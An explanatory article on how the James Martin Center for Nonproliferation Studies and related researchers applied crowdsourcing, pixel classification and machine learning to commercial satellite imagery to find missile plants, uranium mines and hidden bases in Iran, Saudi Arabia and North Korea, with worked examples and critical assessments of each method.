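# How the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies has used machine learning on satellite imagery

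## What is the Center, and why did it turn to automated tools?

The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (the Center, or CNS in its own publications) is a research and training organisation in Monterey, California. It works against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and the missiles that carry them. William Potter founded it in 1989 and still directs it. It belongs to Middlebury, the Vermont college that also runs a graduate school in Monterey, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies. CNS (2025) calls itself the largest American nongovernmental organisation devoted exclusively to nonproliferation research and training.

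The Center's staff practise open-source analysis, which means they research weapons programmes using only public or commercially available information, such as state media, archives, trade records and commercial satellite images. From about 2016 the Center looked for ways to search more of those images than its analysts could view. It began with a crowd of invited experts and moved on to machine learning, in which software derives its rules for sorting data from the data instead of having a programmer write them. In later projects it tried such tools on a missile plant in Saudi Arabia, on uranium mines and on the roads of North Korea.

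### What the analysts look for

Much of the image work consists of finding physical traces of testing and building. In *Geo4Nonpro 2.0*, Hanham, Lewis and colleagues (2018) identified what they took to be four stands for firing rocket motors horizontally, inside a large crater at Shahrud, an Iranian missile-testing facility. Two images from June 2017, eight days apart, appeared to show one stand before and after a firing. The team also noted that Shahrud had no large stores for liquid propellant, which fitted the idea that Iran was developing solid-fuel missiles there. At Korla, in north-western China, the analysts noticed that a large radar rotated shortly before tests of missile interceptors, and they thought its direction at the moment of intercept could help identify the kind of test.

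Two missile launches near Kusong, North Korea, left burn marks of different sizes. Jeffrey Lewis, who directed the Center's East Asia programme, told Middlebury that the large mark from the first launch meant that the missile had "failed spectacularly" and that the second missile "did much better". The images did not show what type of missile was launched, though Lewis thought it could have been an intercontinental one.

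To read a scar like that, an analyst needs a sharp image of the right place at nearly the right time. An image's sharpness depends on its resolution, the width of ground that one pixel covers. Landsat, the US government's long-running series of Earth-observation satellites, has a resolution of 30 metres, so each pixel covers 900 square metres. The small satellites of Planet, a company in San Francisco, have a resolution of about 3 metres, so about a hundred of their pixels fit inside one of Landsat's. The figures below show the effect of this difference at Shahrud, which covers roughly 35 square kilometres.

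| Satellite | Resolution | Ground in one pixel | Pixels needed to cover Shahrud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landsat | 30 m | 900 m² | about 39,000 |
| Planet's daily images | 3 m | 9 m² | about 3.9 million |
| TerraSAR-X (radar) | about 1 m | about 1 m² | about 35 million |
| Pleiades | 0.5 m | 0.25 m² | 140 million |

A single Landsat pixel can cover a whole building, while a 50-centimetre image can show vehicles. But a satellite that sharp photographs only a narrow strip, and usually only when someone orders the image, so an analyst must already know where to look. Searching everywhere by hand is impractical. Iran contains some 47,000 areas the size of Shahrud. An analyst who spent half a minute on each would need about 390 hours, or nearly ten working weeks, to check the country once, and Planet would have photographed it again every day in the meantime.

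Planet's remedy is to use coarse images to decide where to take sharp ones, which it calls "tip and cue". Benito's *How Analysts Uncover Covert Nuclear Facilities with Planet Data* describes how Lewis's team used it in September 2020, after an explosion at Iran's Natanz nuclear complex. The team scanned daily images for signs of digging near Natanz, then ordered a picture of the new construction from SkySat, Planet's sharper satellites. Benito works for Planet and ends with an invitation to a webinar, so this is marketing, but the routine is simple enough to believe. The search also depended on a public announcement of the new plant by the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation. Governments do not usually announce secret sites, but software could help find them if it could search coarse images of a whole region and give people a short list of places to examine.

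### Optical, multispectral and radar images

Ordinary optical images record red, green and blue light. Multispectral sensors add a few bands the eye cannot see, including near-infrared, which healthy plants reflect strongly and burned plants do not. At Kusong, the analysts worked with Planet to display that band in red, which made the scorched ground around the airstrip stand out.

Each kind of surface reflects its own pattern of light across different wavelengths, called its spectral signature. An analyst can use these signatures to tell materials apart if a sensor records enough bands, or ranges of wavelengths, and hyperspectral sensors record a great many. In 2018 Hanham and colleagues still rated Hyperion, an instrument with 220 bands, the best source of hyperspectral data, although its resolution was only 30 metres and it had gone out of service the year before. No company had a commercial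 replacement in orbit at the time.

Synthetic aperture radar forms images from reflected radio waves, so it works at night and through cloud. It also suits change detection, the automatic comparison of two images of the same place taken at different times. The team compared radar images of Shahrud from 28 February and 22 March 2018 and saw signs that heavy vehicles, probably cranes, had been working at night. Optical images that Planet took soon afterwards showed disturbed soil of the kind that a motor test leaves. The two sets of images were more persuasive together than either would have been alone. But radar images are harder to interpret than photographs, and in 2018 the Center's own staff were still learning to interpret them.

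### What the companies supplied

For nearly all of this the Center depended on companies, and the terms are only partly public.

Planet supplied the Center with images, and its satellites passed over so often that it was frequently the only company with a picture from a given day. The Center's analysts could download images themselves, Planet helped process them, and some of the Institute's students became interns at Planet. Middlebury and Planet have both described the arrangement without mentioning a price.

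Airbus, the European aerospace group, agreed in 2017 to share data and expertise from its TerraSAR-X radar satellite. That September, two of its specialists spent three days in Monterey teaching the team how radar bounces off objects. Airbus provided only low-resolution picture files at first. By the autumn of 2018 it had supplied full-resolution data for two places, Shahrud and North Korea's nuclear test site at Punggye-ri, and it considered each request to aim the satellite individually. The Center also had radar pictures of shelters in Kaliningrad that might have housed Russian Iskander missiles, but outside experts could not examine them because the pictures had not cleared export controls when Hanham and colleagues went to press.

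Also in September 2017, Harris Geospatial, the American firm that makes the image-analysis program ENVI, trained three of the Center's researchers in hyperspectral work at its Colorado offices. The Center then hired the firm to rebuild a website. Capella Space became another source of radar images. According to the notes of Arms Control Wonk, the podcast that Lewis presents with Aaron Stein, the team used Capella's data to watch for tests of the Burevestnik nuclear-powered cruise missile on Novaya Zemlya, a Russian Arctic archipelago that is almost always cloudy. The notes don't include the terms of the Center's arrangement with Capella.

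### Geo4Nonpro: a crowd of experts

The website Harris rebuilt, Geo4Nonpro, was the Center's first attempt to share the work of examining satellite images among many people. Users marked what they recognised in images of known or suspected weapons sites. The Center launched Geo4Nonpro in April 2016 at a State Department forum at Stanford University, and by May it had invited 526 specialists in weapons, imagery or particular regions. In the later version, a user who opened a "campaign" on one site could lay two images over a map, fade them in and out, and drop a pin with a note identifying a feature, such as a security entrance or a possible radar truck.

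Of the 526, 45 percent (237) joined. Hanham and colleagues judged that sample too small for machine-learning programs that could automate the analysis. They did not explain why, but it was probably because image-recognition software usually learns from thousands of examples that people have already labelled. The experts' pins could have served as labels if there had been enough of them.

The Center relaunched the site in June 2018, but the team's own review found that its campaigns drew few contributions. A campaign on missile-motor plants around Hamhung in North Korea received a handful of pins, and an image of a bombed chemical-weapons site at Homs in Syria received one. Barzah, another Syrian site, received nearly 30, all from a single user who claimed to be a high-school junior. Nobody outside the project had annotated the new radar image of Punggye-ri, so a team member placed a few pins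 to help beginners. Users preferred places in the news and objects that are easy to recognise, such as launch pads.

The crowd's best result came at Shahrud, where a new volunteer spotted a fresh burn scar soon after the image was posted. Hanham and colleagues attribute this to the small frame of the new images, which showed only the crater and left little else to look at. Small frames make sense for a crowdsourcing website, but the result is discouraging for anyone who hoped to use a crowd for searching, because the Center had already found the place to look.

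### Kangson

People also made the Center's most famous find of the period. In May 2018 the *Washington Post* reported that North Korea was secretly enriching uranium, concentrating the isotope that fuels reactors and bombs, near a place it called "Kangsong". The first description came from a defector who had reportedly worked nearby. In July researchers at the Center used public information and high-resolution images to match the reports to a particular complex. An intelligence source confirmed the location to Ankit Panda of *The Diplomat*, who broke the story. Four images taken between 2002 and 2008 showed the main building in the early stages of construction, then the roads and smaller buildings that followed.

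Hanham and colleagues call Kangson Geo4Nonpro's "most impressive discovery", but by their own account the website's role was to publish the images. Neither software nor the site's users found Kangson. The users labelled the entrance, the monuments and the housing, and Panda mentioned several of those features in the article. Traffic then overwhelmed the site, and nobody could add a pin for a couple of days.

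Olli Heinonen, a former deputy head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), disputed the identification in 2020, arguing that the complex looked more like a factory for centrifuge parts than an enrichment plant. The agency has since moved toward the enrichment view, and by 2025 its director general, Rafael Grossi, was referring to Kangson as an undeclared enrichment facility. Its inspectors have not been inside because North Korea expelled them in 2009.

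### Automated work on other open data

Online marketplace listings, like satellite images, became too numerous for the Center's staff to review. In *Searching for Illicit Dual Use Items in Online Marketplaces*, Lee, Arno and Salisbury (2017) tried to measure the online trade in dual-use goods, which have civilian uses but can also help to make weapons. They found that off-the-shelf tools and basic programming skills were enough to collect listings on a large scale, but the data was generally of poor quality. They expected machine learning to improve it and wanted marketplaces and compliance officials to work together more closely.

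Withorne (2020), in *Machine Learning Applications in Nonproliferation*, tested machine learning on ordinary photographs of export-controlled goods. The researchers went through eight official control lists by hand, chose items and collected pictures of them from the internet. They left out items that had too few good pictures and items that regulators control solely because of their material. They then trained a convolutional neural network, a type of program that classifies a picture by combining information from small regions of it, to recognise the remaining items. Withorne reported a successful proof of concept, but it did not include a trial on a real case. Withorne thought full automation unlikely because the program recognised shapes, while export rules often depend on material or size. For example, a distillation column made of uncontrolled stainless steel can have the same shape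 as a controlled one.

Another large collection contained publications that North Korean scientists had written with foreign colleagues. Pollack and LaFoy (2018) studied these in *North Korea's International Scientific Collaborations*, using a dataset that runs from 1958 to April 2018. NPR's *Open Scientific Collaboration May Be Helping North Korea Cheat Nuclear Sanctions* (2018) put the number of papers at 1,304. At least 100 dealt with identifiable dual-use technology, according to *Scientific Collaboration May Help North Korea Evade Sanctions* by the MacArthur Foundation, which is one of the Institute's funders.

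### The Center and its imagery team in 2026

The Center is continuing while the graduate school it developed alongside closes. According to Middlebury, its trustees voted in August 2025 to end the Institute's in-person programmes, and the college later decided to wind down the remaining online degrees, with everything due to finish by the summer of 2027. The trustees kept the research centres that could support themselves, and Middlebury named the Center as one that would continue, with offices in Monterey, Washington, Vermont and Vienna. In May 2026 Middlebury announced exclusive talks with a buyer for the campus, the Californian institution Soka University of America, and on 19 August Soka University of America (2026) announced that it had established a second campus there. Soka is taking over selected graduate programmes, including nonproliferation and terrorism studies, but the Center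 stays with Middlebury.

The Center remains active. In April 2026 it held a conference at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, about the risks and uses of AI in the nuclear and biological fields (CNS, *Center-Related News*). In July its undergraduate fellows presented their summer's research, with Soka among the sponsors (Toki, 2026, *CNS Summer Undergraduate Fellows Share Research with Longtime Supporters*).

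The team behind the Center's best-known satellite work has left, however. In 2025 Lewis and colleagues were still at Middlebury, where they assessed the damage to Iran's nuclear sites after that year's fighting with Israel and, as Fillmore reported for the college, contradicted some of the Trump administration's statements. That September the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI), an American think tank, made Lewis and Sam Lair fellows, though FPRI (2025) still described Lair as a member of the Center's open-source intelligence team. They moved more fully on 23 July 2026, when FPRI (2026) launched an Initiative for Deterrence and Arms Control under Lewis, with Lair, John Ford, Michael Duitsman and Seth Hosford on its full-time staff. In September Lewis also became the William J. Perry Lecturer at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, according to CISAC (2026).

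The new group intends to build its own open-source tools, according to FPRI's *Initiative for Deterrence and Arms Control*. It has also returned to a familiar subject. In FPRI's *Iranian Missile Production Infrastructure after Epic Fury*, published in October 2026, Lair, Hosford, Duitsman and Ford surveyed three Iranian missile sites, including Shahrud. They chose the three because they were the largest production sites and had the most visible infrastructure. They found evidence of activity underground and limited rebuilding above ground. They could do the survey only because a hold on commercial images of the Middle East had ended a few months earlier. Six weeks after they published, the American government was asking satellite companies to restrict such images, for fear that Iran would use them to target US troops, according to Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict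 Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026).

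## How did software pick out a missile plant in coarse images?

The Center's fullest account of using software to find a weapons site concerns a missile base near Dawadmi, in central Saudi Arabia. An analyst writing for the defence publisher *Jane's* identified the base in 2013 from high-resolution images. The Center's staff gave it low priority and checked it only every few years, when a sharp new image appeared for free on Google Earth. In 2018 they realised that the base had gained a large new plant, apparently a factory for solid-fuel ballistic missiles. They then went back to Landsat's 30-metre images to find out whether software could have revealed the construction sooner.

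The Center described the exercise in *Land Use for Nonproliferation Applications*, an article in Trajectory Magazine. NV5 Geospatial (2021), which now sells the ENVI program, lists the article on its website, dated 3 September 2021. Parts of the article read like an advertisement for ENVI, but the analysts also described an attempt that failed.

### A comparison that found only shadows

The analysts used two Landsat images, one from April 2013 and one from November 2014, that look nearly the same even to a trained eye. They first ran a commercial change-detection program on the pair. In its simplest form, such a program subtracts each pixel's value in one image from its value in the other and flags large differences.

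The program flagged only changes in shadow. The season is a likely reason, since the sun is lower over Saudi Arabia in November than in April and casts longer shadows. Ground that falls into shadow can change more in brightness than sand covered by a pale roof. The analysts did not fault the program, because they had set it to detect differences in brightness when they wanted to find changes in land use.

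Their second approach used spectral signatures. They would sort the pixels of the 2013 image into classes, find one that corresponded to buildings, and check whether it covered more ground in 2014.

### Sorting pixels without labels

The Center used unsupervised classification, in which the analyst chooses the number of classes and the program forms them by grouping similar pixels. The Center's article does not name the version it used, but all versions work on much the same principle. NV5 Geospatial's *Classification Tutorial* explains a common one called ISODATA.

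In this invented example, an image has six pixels, with brightness measured in two bands on a scale from 0 to 255, and the software is asked to sort the pixels into two classes. The last column of the table is for a second image, discussed below.

| Pixel | On the ground | Red | Near-infrared | Class after first round | Final class | Final class in second image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | sand | 20 | 30 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
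| B | sand | 22 | 32 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | sand (later a metal roof) | 24 | 34 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| D | cleared earth | 46 | 53 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| E | grey roof | 50 | 56 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| F | white roof | 70 | 80 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The program first spaces two class centres evenly across the range of the data, here at (20, 30) and (70, 80). It assigns every pixel to the nearer centre. Pixel D is 34.7 units from the first centre and 36.1 from the second, so it joins the sand in class 1. The program then moves each centre to the average of its members, which gives (28, 37) and (60, 68). Now D is 23.9 units from the first centre and 20.5 from the second, so it switches to class 2. The program averages again, no more pixels switch class, and the sorting ends. On a real image, ENVI by default stops when fewer than 2 percent of pixels switch class in a round, or after ten rounds.

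The result is a map of ones and twos that doesn't show what either number means. *Unsupervised Classification*, a University of Southampton teaching page, calls such classes "anonymous" because the user has to work out what they physically represent.

At Dawadmi, the analysts had ENVI sort the image into 30 classes instead of the default five, then looked for any that matched buildings, roads or cleared ground. Class 30 covered most of the buildings and some disturbed earth, but missed some man-made features. It lined up well with the buildings in a sharp image from the same period. The sorting took a few seconds, and they judged the result good enough for deciding whether a place deserved a closer look.

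In supervised classification, the analyst first outlines and labels some known buildings, roads and fields on the image, and the program then assigns each remaining pixel to the class whose examples it matches best. ENVI's default method assigns each pixel to its most probable class, allowing for how much the examples in each class vary. Another method, the Spectral Angle Mapper, compares the proportions between bands and largely ignores overall brightness. A white roof with band values of (70, 80) would still match itself at (35, 40) in half the light, which helps where there are shadows.

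But supervised classification needs good examples, and roads and fields look very different from one region to another. Nobody has compiled a good collection of signatures for the remote places that interest the Center, which made the unsupervised method attractive.

### Class 30 in the second image

The analysts then performed "the same analysis" on the 2014 image. Class 30 covered much more ground than before, and when they laid it over a picture from Planet, the new areas corresponded to a large expansion of the base. (One caption dates this later layer to April 2013, apparently by mistake.)

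The comparison works only if class 30 stands for the same kind of surface in both images, which may not be true if the program sorts each image separately. Suppose that in the invented example, pixel C is covered with a shiny metal roof, which measures (110, 120), and nothing else changes. The range of the data is now wider, so the program places its starting centres at (20, 30) and (110, 120). Only the two brightest roofs end up in class 2, so adding a building has shrunk that class from three pixels to two. The grey roof and the cleared earth fall into class 1 with the sand, although neither has changed.

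With real images, the light and the season also shift the values, and NV5 Geospatial notes that ISODATA can split, merge and delete classes as it runs. One remedy is to correct both images for differences in light, keep the class centres from the first, and assign the second image's pixels to those. In the example, this correctly puts the new roof in class 2, raising its total to four. The Center does not say in its article whether the analysts reused the 2013 classes. The match with Planet's picture suggests that class 30 still tracked the construction, but an analyst had to check this. Landsat 8 passed over the site roughly 36 times between the two dates, and an automatic system would have had to keep its classes comparable across all those passes.

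Another weakness of class 30 is that it mixes buildings with bare earth, which radar may help to separate. *Nuclear surveillance from space* (Lopatka, 2022) includes an image of North Korea's Yongbyon nuclear centre by Steven De La Fuente, a graduate research assistant at the Middlebury Institute. The image combines Planet's near-infrared data with two sets of radar data, in which buildings leave a distinctive pattern. Lopatka wrote that machine learning with such data appeared to separate rural from built-up land better than earlier programs had with ordinary optical images.

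### Could an alert have come years earlier?

The Center's analysts concluded that they could have automated the whole procedure with a program that fetched each new Landsat image and alerted them when land use changed. They could then have ordered a high-resolution image several years earlier, before the plant was complete, and perhaps altered the policy debate.

The analysts chose the place, the dates and the class when they already knew what was there. The test therefore shows that the construction was detectable in free images by late 2014. It doesn't show how often the same procedure would flag a quarry or a housing estate, because the analysts did not report running it anywhere else. The claim is more believable for a short watch list of known missile bases, which would have included Dawadmi, because almost any new construction at those sites is worth a look.

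Even so, doubts about the plant also slowed the Center. In their podcast episode *From Bone Saws to Ballistic Missiles*, Lewis and Stein (2019) say that the analyst Fabian Hinz looked at the base in the summer of 2018 and thought it had acquired a solid-propellant plant. The others doubted it. They assumed that news of such a sale would have leaked and that nobody would build the plant at a known missile base. Lewis took a quick look and put the idea aside until the autumn. The murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in the Saudi consulate in Istanbul changed Lewis's mind, because it suggested that the Saudi government would take bigger risks than he had supposed.

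For some months, the team could see the construction and a colleague had the right explanation for it, but the team did not pursue it. An alert in 2014 would have gone to people with the same assumptions, at a time when the buildings were less complete.

They also needed a much sharper picture to identify the plant, because Landsat images are too coarse to show details such as lightning rods. Planet's SkySat took one with a resolution better than 80 centimetres, and the Associated Press caption in Dawn's *Experts, images suggest a Saudi ballistic missile programme is in the works* dates Planet's image of the site to 13 November 2018. Lewis pointed to tall buildings, suitable for pouring propellant into upright motor casings, which stood far apart so that an explosion in one would not destroy the next. There were lightning rods everywhere, as at Chinese plants. The most persuasive feature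 was a test stand that looked like a half-size copy of one at Lantian in China, including the unusual cover over the place where the flame comes out. Lewis thought the plant looked Chinese but could not rule out Pakistani help. Michael Elleman and Joseph Bermudez, two outside experts who examined the images for the *Washington Post*, agreed that they appeared to show a place for producing and testing rocket engines, according to NDTV's *Can Saudi Arabia Produce Ballistic Missiles*, a reprint of the *Post*'s January 2019 story.

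The Center's article dates confirmation by US officials to late 2019, but the news came out earlier. On 5 June, CNN (2019) reported US intelligence that Saudi Arabia had expanded its missile infrastructure and technology through recent purchases from China, citing three unnamed sources. The CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence declined to comment. Taheran nevertheless treated the report as official confirmation in *U.S. Confirms Saudi Ballistic Missile Production*.

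CNN reported that the Trump administration did not initially tell key members of Congress what it knew, and that Democratic staff on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee found out through other channels. This also complicates the argument about policy, because an earlier warning from the Center might have been news to senators but not to the administration. One senator cited the *Post*'s story when questioning the secretary of state that April. CNN did not report when the intelligence agencies first learned of the plant.

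The Center kept watching the plant in Planet's images, and its analysts later spotted by eye that the plant had burned leftover propellant in a pit between 26 October and 2 November 2021. Lewis and Schmerler reported this in *Saudi Arabia Producing Ballistic Missiles* (November 2021). They considered it the first unambiguous evidence that the plant was making missiles.

### A plan for finding uranium mines

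In the same month that the Dawadmi plant became public, the Center published a more ambitious proposal for software, *Eyes on U* (Liu, Rodgers and colleagues, 2019). It was the last of four papers on monitoring uranium mines and the mills that extract uranium from ore. An earlier paper in the series, *Monitoring Uranium Mining and Milling in China and North Korea* (2018), estimated North Korean production from the number and size of the settling tanks at the country's mills. *Eyes on U* examined what machine learning and other kinds of imagery could add.

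Copper mines and mills look very similar to uranium ones because they use much of the same equipment. An electrowinning plant, which uses an electric current to recover metal from solution, usually indicates copper, while an ion-exchange plant is a strong sign of uranium. *Identification of Uranium Mill Sites From Open Source Satellite Images* also reports that large mainstream copper mills are on average four to five times the size of uranium mills. These rules have exceptions. The Olympic Dam mine in Australia, whose plant Liu and colleagues used to illustrate electrowinning, produces both metals.

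They described two ways for a program to search images for mines. Pixel-based classification starts from individual pixels and builds up a picture from them and their neighbours. Object-based classification sorts whole groups of pixels, so it can also use relations between the pixels in a group, such as texture, which is how much they vary. Four pixels with brightness values of 49, 50, 51 and 50 have the same average as four with values of 20, 80, 30 and 70. The first group might be a smooth pond of mill waste and the second a yard full of machinery, and the program could tell them apart by texture.

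Liu and colleagues wrote that several studies had found object-based classification likely to be more accurate for change detection, but the study they cited gives that claim little support. In *A comparison of pixel-based and object-based image analysis* (2012), Duro, Franklin and Dubé mapped farmland with three learning methods and found no statistically significant difference in overall accuracy between the two approaches.

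The plan also included a library of spectral signatures. A researcher would outline a uniform patch, such as a waste pile, in a hyperspectral image and average the brightness of its pixels in each band. With Hyperion, the retired NASA instrument, that gave a curve of 220 points. The researcher would repeat this for hundreds of images taken on different days, correct them for sunlight, satellite angle and atmosphere, and average the results into a general signature for uranium mines. A program could then look for similar curves elsewhere.

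The Center's researchers tried the first steps on open-pit mines but could not get a signature for uranium, because ore contains too little of it to detect in pixels 30 metres wide. Later estimates for Pyongsan, North Korea's only confirmed uranium mine, put the average uranium content of its ore at 0.01 to 0.03 percent. Liu and colleagues still wrote elsewhere in the paper that Hyperion's images had "shown promise" for building a library of signatures. Perhaps they meant signatures of whole waste piles and ponds, which do not depend on detecting uranium.

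The researchers wanted sharper hyperspectral images but did not expect many soon. DESIS, a newer instrument sent to the International Space Station in June 2018, had 235 bands, but its pixels were also 30 metres wide. Researchers have since made some progress with fewer bands. *Mapping abandoned uranium mine features using Worldview-3 imagery* (2023) uses 16-band images to map exposed rock and waste piles left by old uranium mines in Texas, though the researchers knew the area's mining history before they started.

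Near-infrared images, which are much easier to get, had already helped at Pyongsan. An ordinary image showed a green patch in a lake near the mill, which could have been algae. In the near-infrared version, living plants appeared red but the patch stayed green. Liu and colleagues examined the picture by eye and concluded that the patch was very probably chemical waste from the mill. They also described a machine-learning method and its likely benefits, but did not report training or testing a detector.

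### Two trials at Stanford

Sulgiye Park and Federico Derby at Stanford later tried parts of this approach in North Korea. They used the spectral curve of Pyongsan as a reference and searched the country for similar pixels in images from Sentinel-2, a European satellite with far fewer bands than Hyperion. After comparing the matches with geological records, they listed about 18 "hotspots". CISAC stressed that these were places for further study and that a match did not imply a mine. Most of the hotspots lay beside a particular limestone formation, where the geology partly resembles Pyongsan's. This makes uranium deposits there more plausible, but it could also mean that the search was detecting a type of rock, whether or not anyone was mining it.

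In *Assessing Uranium Ore Processing Activities Using Satellite Imagery at Pyongsan*, Park, McNulty and colleagues (2021) took on the easier task of measuring change at the known mine. Orbital Insight, an American image-analysis company, provided its land-use algorithm in exchange for feedback. The team applied the algorithm to images with a resolution of 1.5 metres, taken between March and May in the years 2017 to 2020. Using images from one season reduced the shadow problems that had spoiled the first attempt at Dawadmi, as well as differences caused by normal seasonal changes in vegetation.

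The algorithm recognised roads, buildings and vegetation, and put everything else under "others". Vegetation shrank by 20 percent over the period, while "others" grew almost fourfold. If all the lost vegetation went into "others", that category began at only about a fifteenth of the vegetated area, so the fourfold growth is less dramatic than it sounds. As with class 30, people had to decide what the category meant, and the researchers concluded from the images that it was mostly the mine and its waste. In Defense One's *North Korean Uranium Mining Picked Up From 2017 to 2020*, Park said the algorithm had cut tens of hours of analysis to less than one.

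Park and colleagues warned that a loss of vegetation does not always mean that a mine has grown. They also could not calculate tonnes of uranium directly from the growing waste heaps, because they did not know how much waste rock the miners removed for each tonne of ore. To assess production, they relied on their own study of the mill's buildings and equipment, which suggested that it could process 750 to 1,200 tonnes of ore a day. The slow growth of the mill's waste pile indicated that North Korea was processing much less.

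## How did the Center search North Korea for hidden missile sites?

At Dawadmi, the Center tested software on a base it already knew. By early 2020 it was working with Planet and OmniSci to search for sites in North Korea that open-source analysts had not yet found. OmniSci was an American company whose software let people explore very large datasets on maps. OmniSci (2020) listed a talk about the project for an online conference on 23–26 March 2020 and described the partnership as recent.

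The Center's analysts had noticed that hidden missile sites in North Korea often lie at the ends of new mountain roads, and the search began with that pattern. OmniSci called them "potential nuclear missile production sites". That phrase suggests factories, but a remote valley at the end of a new road seems more like the setting for a missile base.

Nearly all public information about the project comes from short summaries OmniSci wrote to advertise the talk, and these differ about who did the work. In one, OmniSci wrote that "we" chose the method and combined the data, while in another it credited the Center with the same steps.

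### Mapping the roads

The first step, finding the roads, used machine learning. Planet's *Mapping All of Earth's Roads and Buildings From Space* explains how the company's software did this. Planet ranked its images of an area by cloud, snow and sharpness, then joined the best ones from a chosen period into a mosaic. A neural network identified the pixels that belonged to roads and buildings. The network was a modified U-Net, a design that shrinks an image to capture each pixel's surroundings and then enlarges it to draw exact outlines.

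Planet trained the network on several billion labelled pixels from different regions and seasons. Its engineers found that collecting more varied examples usually helped more than redesigning the network, and "It's the labels, stupid" became a refrain among them. Roads are well suited to this kind of training because they are common and anyone can label them.

Planet supplied a monthly record of road changes in North Korea at a resolution of 5 metres. In principle, a track that was missing from the previous month's map would count as new.

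But Planet also reported that its software sometimes mistook ridges for roads in rugged mountains, which cover much of North Korea. When the software compared two months, a ridge mistaken for a road in both would not show up as a change. But if snow or shadow made the ridge look like a road in only the later one, the comparison would show a new road on a remote mountainside, which is what the analysts were looking for. Planet did not say how often its software mistook ridges for roads, and OmniSci gave no error rate for North Korea.

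### Deciding which roads look suspicious

The Center then combined the roads with three measures of terrain: elevation, percent slope and topographic position. Percent slope is the height gained as a percentage of horizontal distance, so ground that rises 10 metres over 100 metres has a slope of 10 percent. Topographic position is the height of a point relative to the average height of the land around it, and is negative on a valley floor and positive on a ridge.

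Together these made a suitability model, a map that scores each location by how well its features match those of known sites. A person has to decide what counts as a match, unless there are enough past cases for a statistical program to work it out. In an interview with MapScaping, for example, OmniSci's chief data scientist, Mike Flaxman, described a model that used historical data to estimate how much each factor contributed to fire risk along a Californian utility's power lines.

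North Korea had fewer than 20 known sites, probably too few for that approach. The analysts therefore studied the known sites, set the model's parameters partly by hand, and then searched the whole country for similar places. Software found the roads, but people decided that a new mountain road was suspicious and judged what kind of terrain made it more so.

OmniSci's software made it practical to keep adjusting those judgements. North Korea covers about 120,000 square kilometres, or 4.8 billion 5-metre squares, and the model has to do the same small calculation for each. The software runs on graphics processors, which can do thousands of these calculations at once, and Flaxman said it was 10 to 100 times faster than conventional mapping software. A user can select a range on a chart, such as slopes below 15 percent, and the map changes to show only the places that fit.

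OmniSci did not publish the ranges the analysts chose, so this example is invented. Suppose the known sites all lie at the end of a new road, between 200 and 800 metres above sea level, on slopes below 15 percent, and at least 50 metres below the average height of the surrounding land. A location gets one point for each feature that matches and half a point for each near miss, and it becomes a candidate site if it scores at least three points.

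| | Hidden missile base | Small mine | Bare ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| New road ends here | yes (1) | yes (1) | reported in error (1) |
| Elevation | 450 m (1) | 520 m (1) | 900 m (½) |
| Slope | 8% (1) | 18% (½) | 45% (0) |
| Topographic position | 110 m below (1) | 80 m below (1) | 130 m above (0) |
| Score | 4 | 3½ | 1½ |
| Candidate site? | yes | yes | no |

The terrain data rules out the ridge, so a model like this can correct some of the mistakes in the road map, though it might still include a low spur running down into a valley. It includes the mine because a mine, like a missile base, needs a road and fairly level ground, and the data doesn't show what a road is for. Requiring four points would exclude the mine, but also any missile base on an 18 percent slope.

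If the real model required a recent change in the roads, it also could not find bases that North Korea finished before Planet's record began, and some are much older. The United States asked for access to the base at Yeongjeo-dong in 2000, and Kim Jong Il refused, according to Arms Control Wonk's *North Korean Missile Base at Yeongjeo-dong*.

### Hundreds of candidate sites

OmniSci reported that the search had found "hundreds of potential new sites", which the Center planned to explore further and then monitor. The Center does not appear to have published its own account of the search, and there is no public report that any of the sites was a missile site.

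An outside estimate suggests that most of the new sites were false alarms. In August 2025 the Washington think tank CSIS (2025) published the first detailed open-source study confirming a missile base at Sinpung-dong, 27 kilometres from the Chinese border. CSIS counts it among roughly 15 to 20 missile bases, storage sites and support facilities that North Korea has never declared. If that estimate is close, hundreds of new sites cannot all be real. It is not publicly known whether Sinpung-dong was on OmniSci's list.

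If, for example, the list had 300 candidate sites and 10 were real, about 3 percent of checks would succeed. An analyst who could buy sharp images of only 30 sites, picked at random, would expect to find one real site but would have about a one-in-three chance of finding none. The list would still be useful, because North Korea contains about 3,400 areas the size of Shahrud, and an analyst who picked among those at random would succeed only about 0.3 percent of the time.

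A search can also miss real sites. Suppose, again as an illustration, that the filter caught all 18 known sites. It might still miss others. A filter that catches 85 percent of sites has about a 5 percent chance of catching all 18, because 0.85 to the 18th power is about 0.05. We could therefore say, with 95 percent confidence, that the filter catches at least about 85 percent of sites.

Even that would be too generous here, because the analysts set the filter using the known sites, which it would then naturally catch. A fairer test would be to set the filter using 12 sites and try it on the other six, but a perfect result on six sites would only support a detection rate of at least about 61 percent.

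The calculation also assumes that the hidden sites resemble the known ones, and a later find by the Center's team gives reason to doubt that assumption. Radio Free Asia's *North Korea disguises long-range missile base as golf course* (2025) describes a suspected base outside Pyongyang. Using near-infrared images from different stages of construction, the team found that the builders had strengthened new roads and circular launch pads with concrete and then covered them with soil, which made the launch site look like a putting green. Monthly road maps might have picked up the concrete, but a model searching for remote mountain valleys would probably have scored the site low.

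### A trained detector in China

Researchers at the University of Missouri, who were not working with the Center, had already trained software to recognise missile sites themselves rather than roads that might lead to them. In *Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites*, Marcum, Davis and colleagues (2017) searched a stretch of China's south-eastern coast for air-defence sites. These typically have four to six launch pads in a ring or semicircle around a command post.

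The team had only 94 training examples from the rest of China, so it started with a network already trained on 1.2 million ordinary photographs. It also flipped, rotated and shifted each example and made black-and-white copies, which produced 9,504 versions of each and nearly 900,000 in all. The resulting network was 98.2 percent accurate on test images. It did better than similar networks trained on more than 2,000 sites worldwide, probably because the Chinese sites look more alike.

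The network then scanned 19.7 million overlapping squares of imagery, covering about 88,600 square kilometres. The software merged neighbouring detections into a ranked list of about 2,100 candidate sites. Four people with no experience of image analysis went through the list in an average of 42 minutes. Three students with hundreds of hours of experience had needed about 60 hours to search a slightly larger area unaided, or 57 hours when adjusted for the difference in area.

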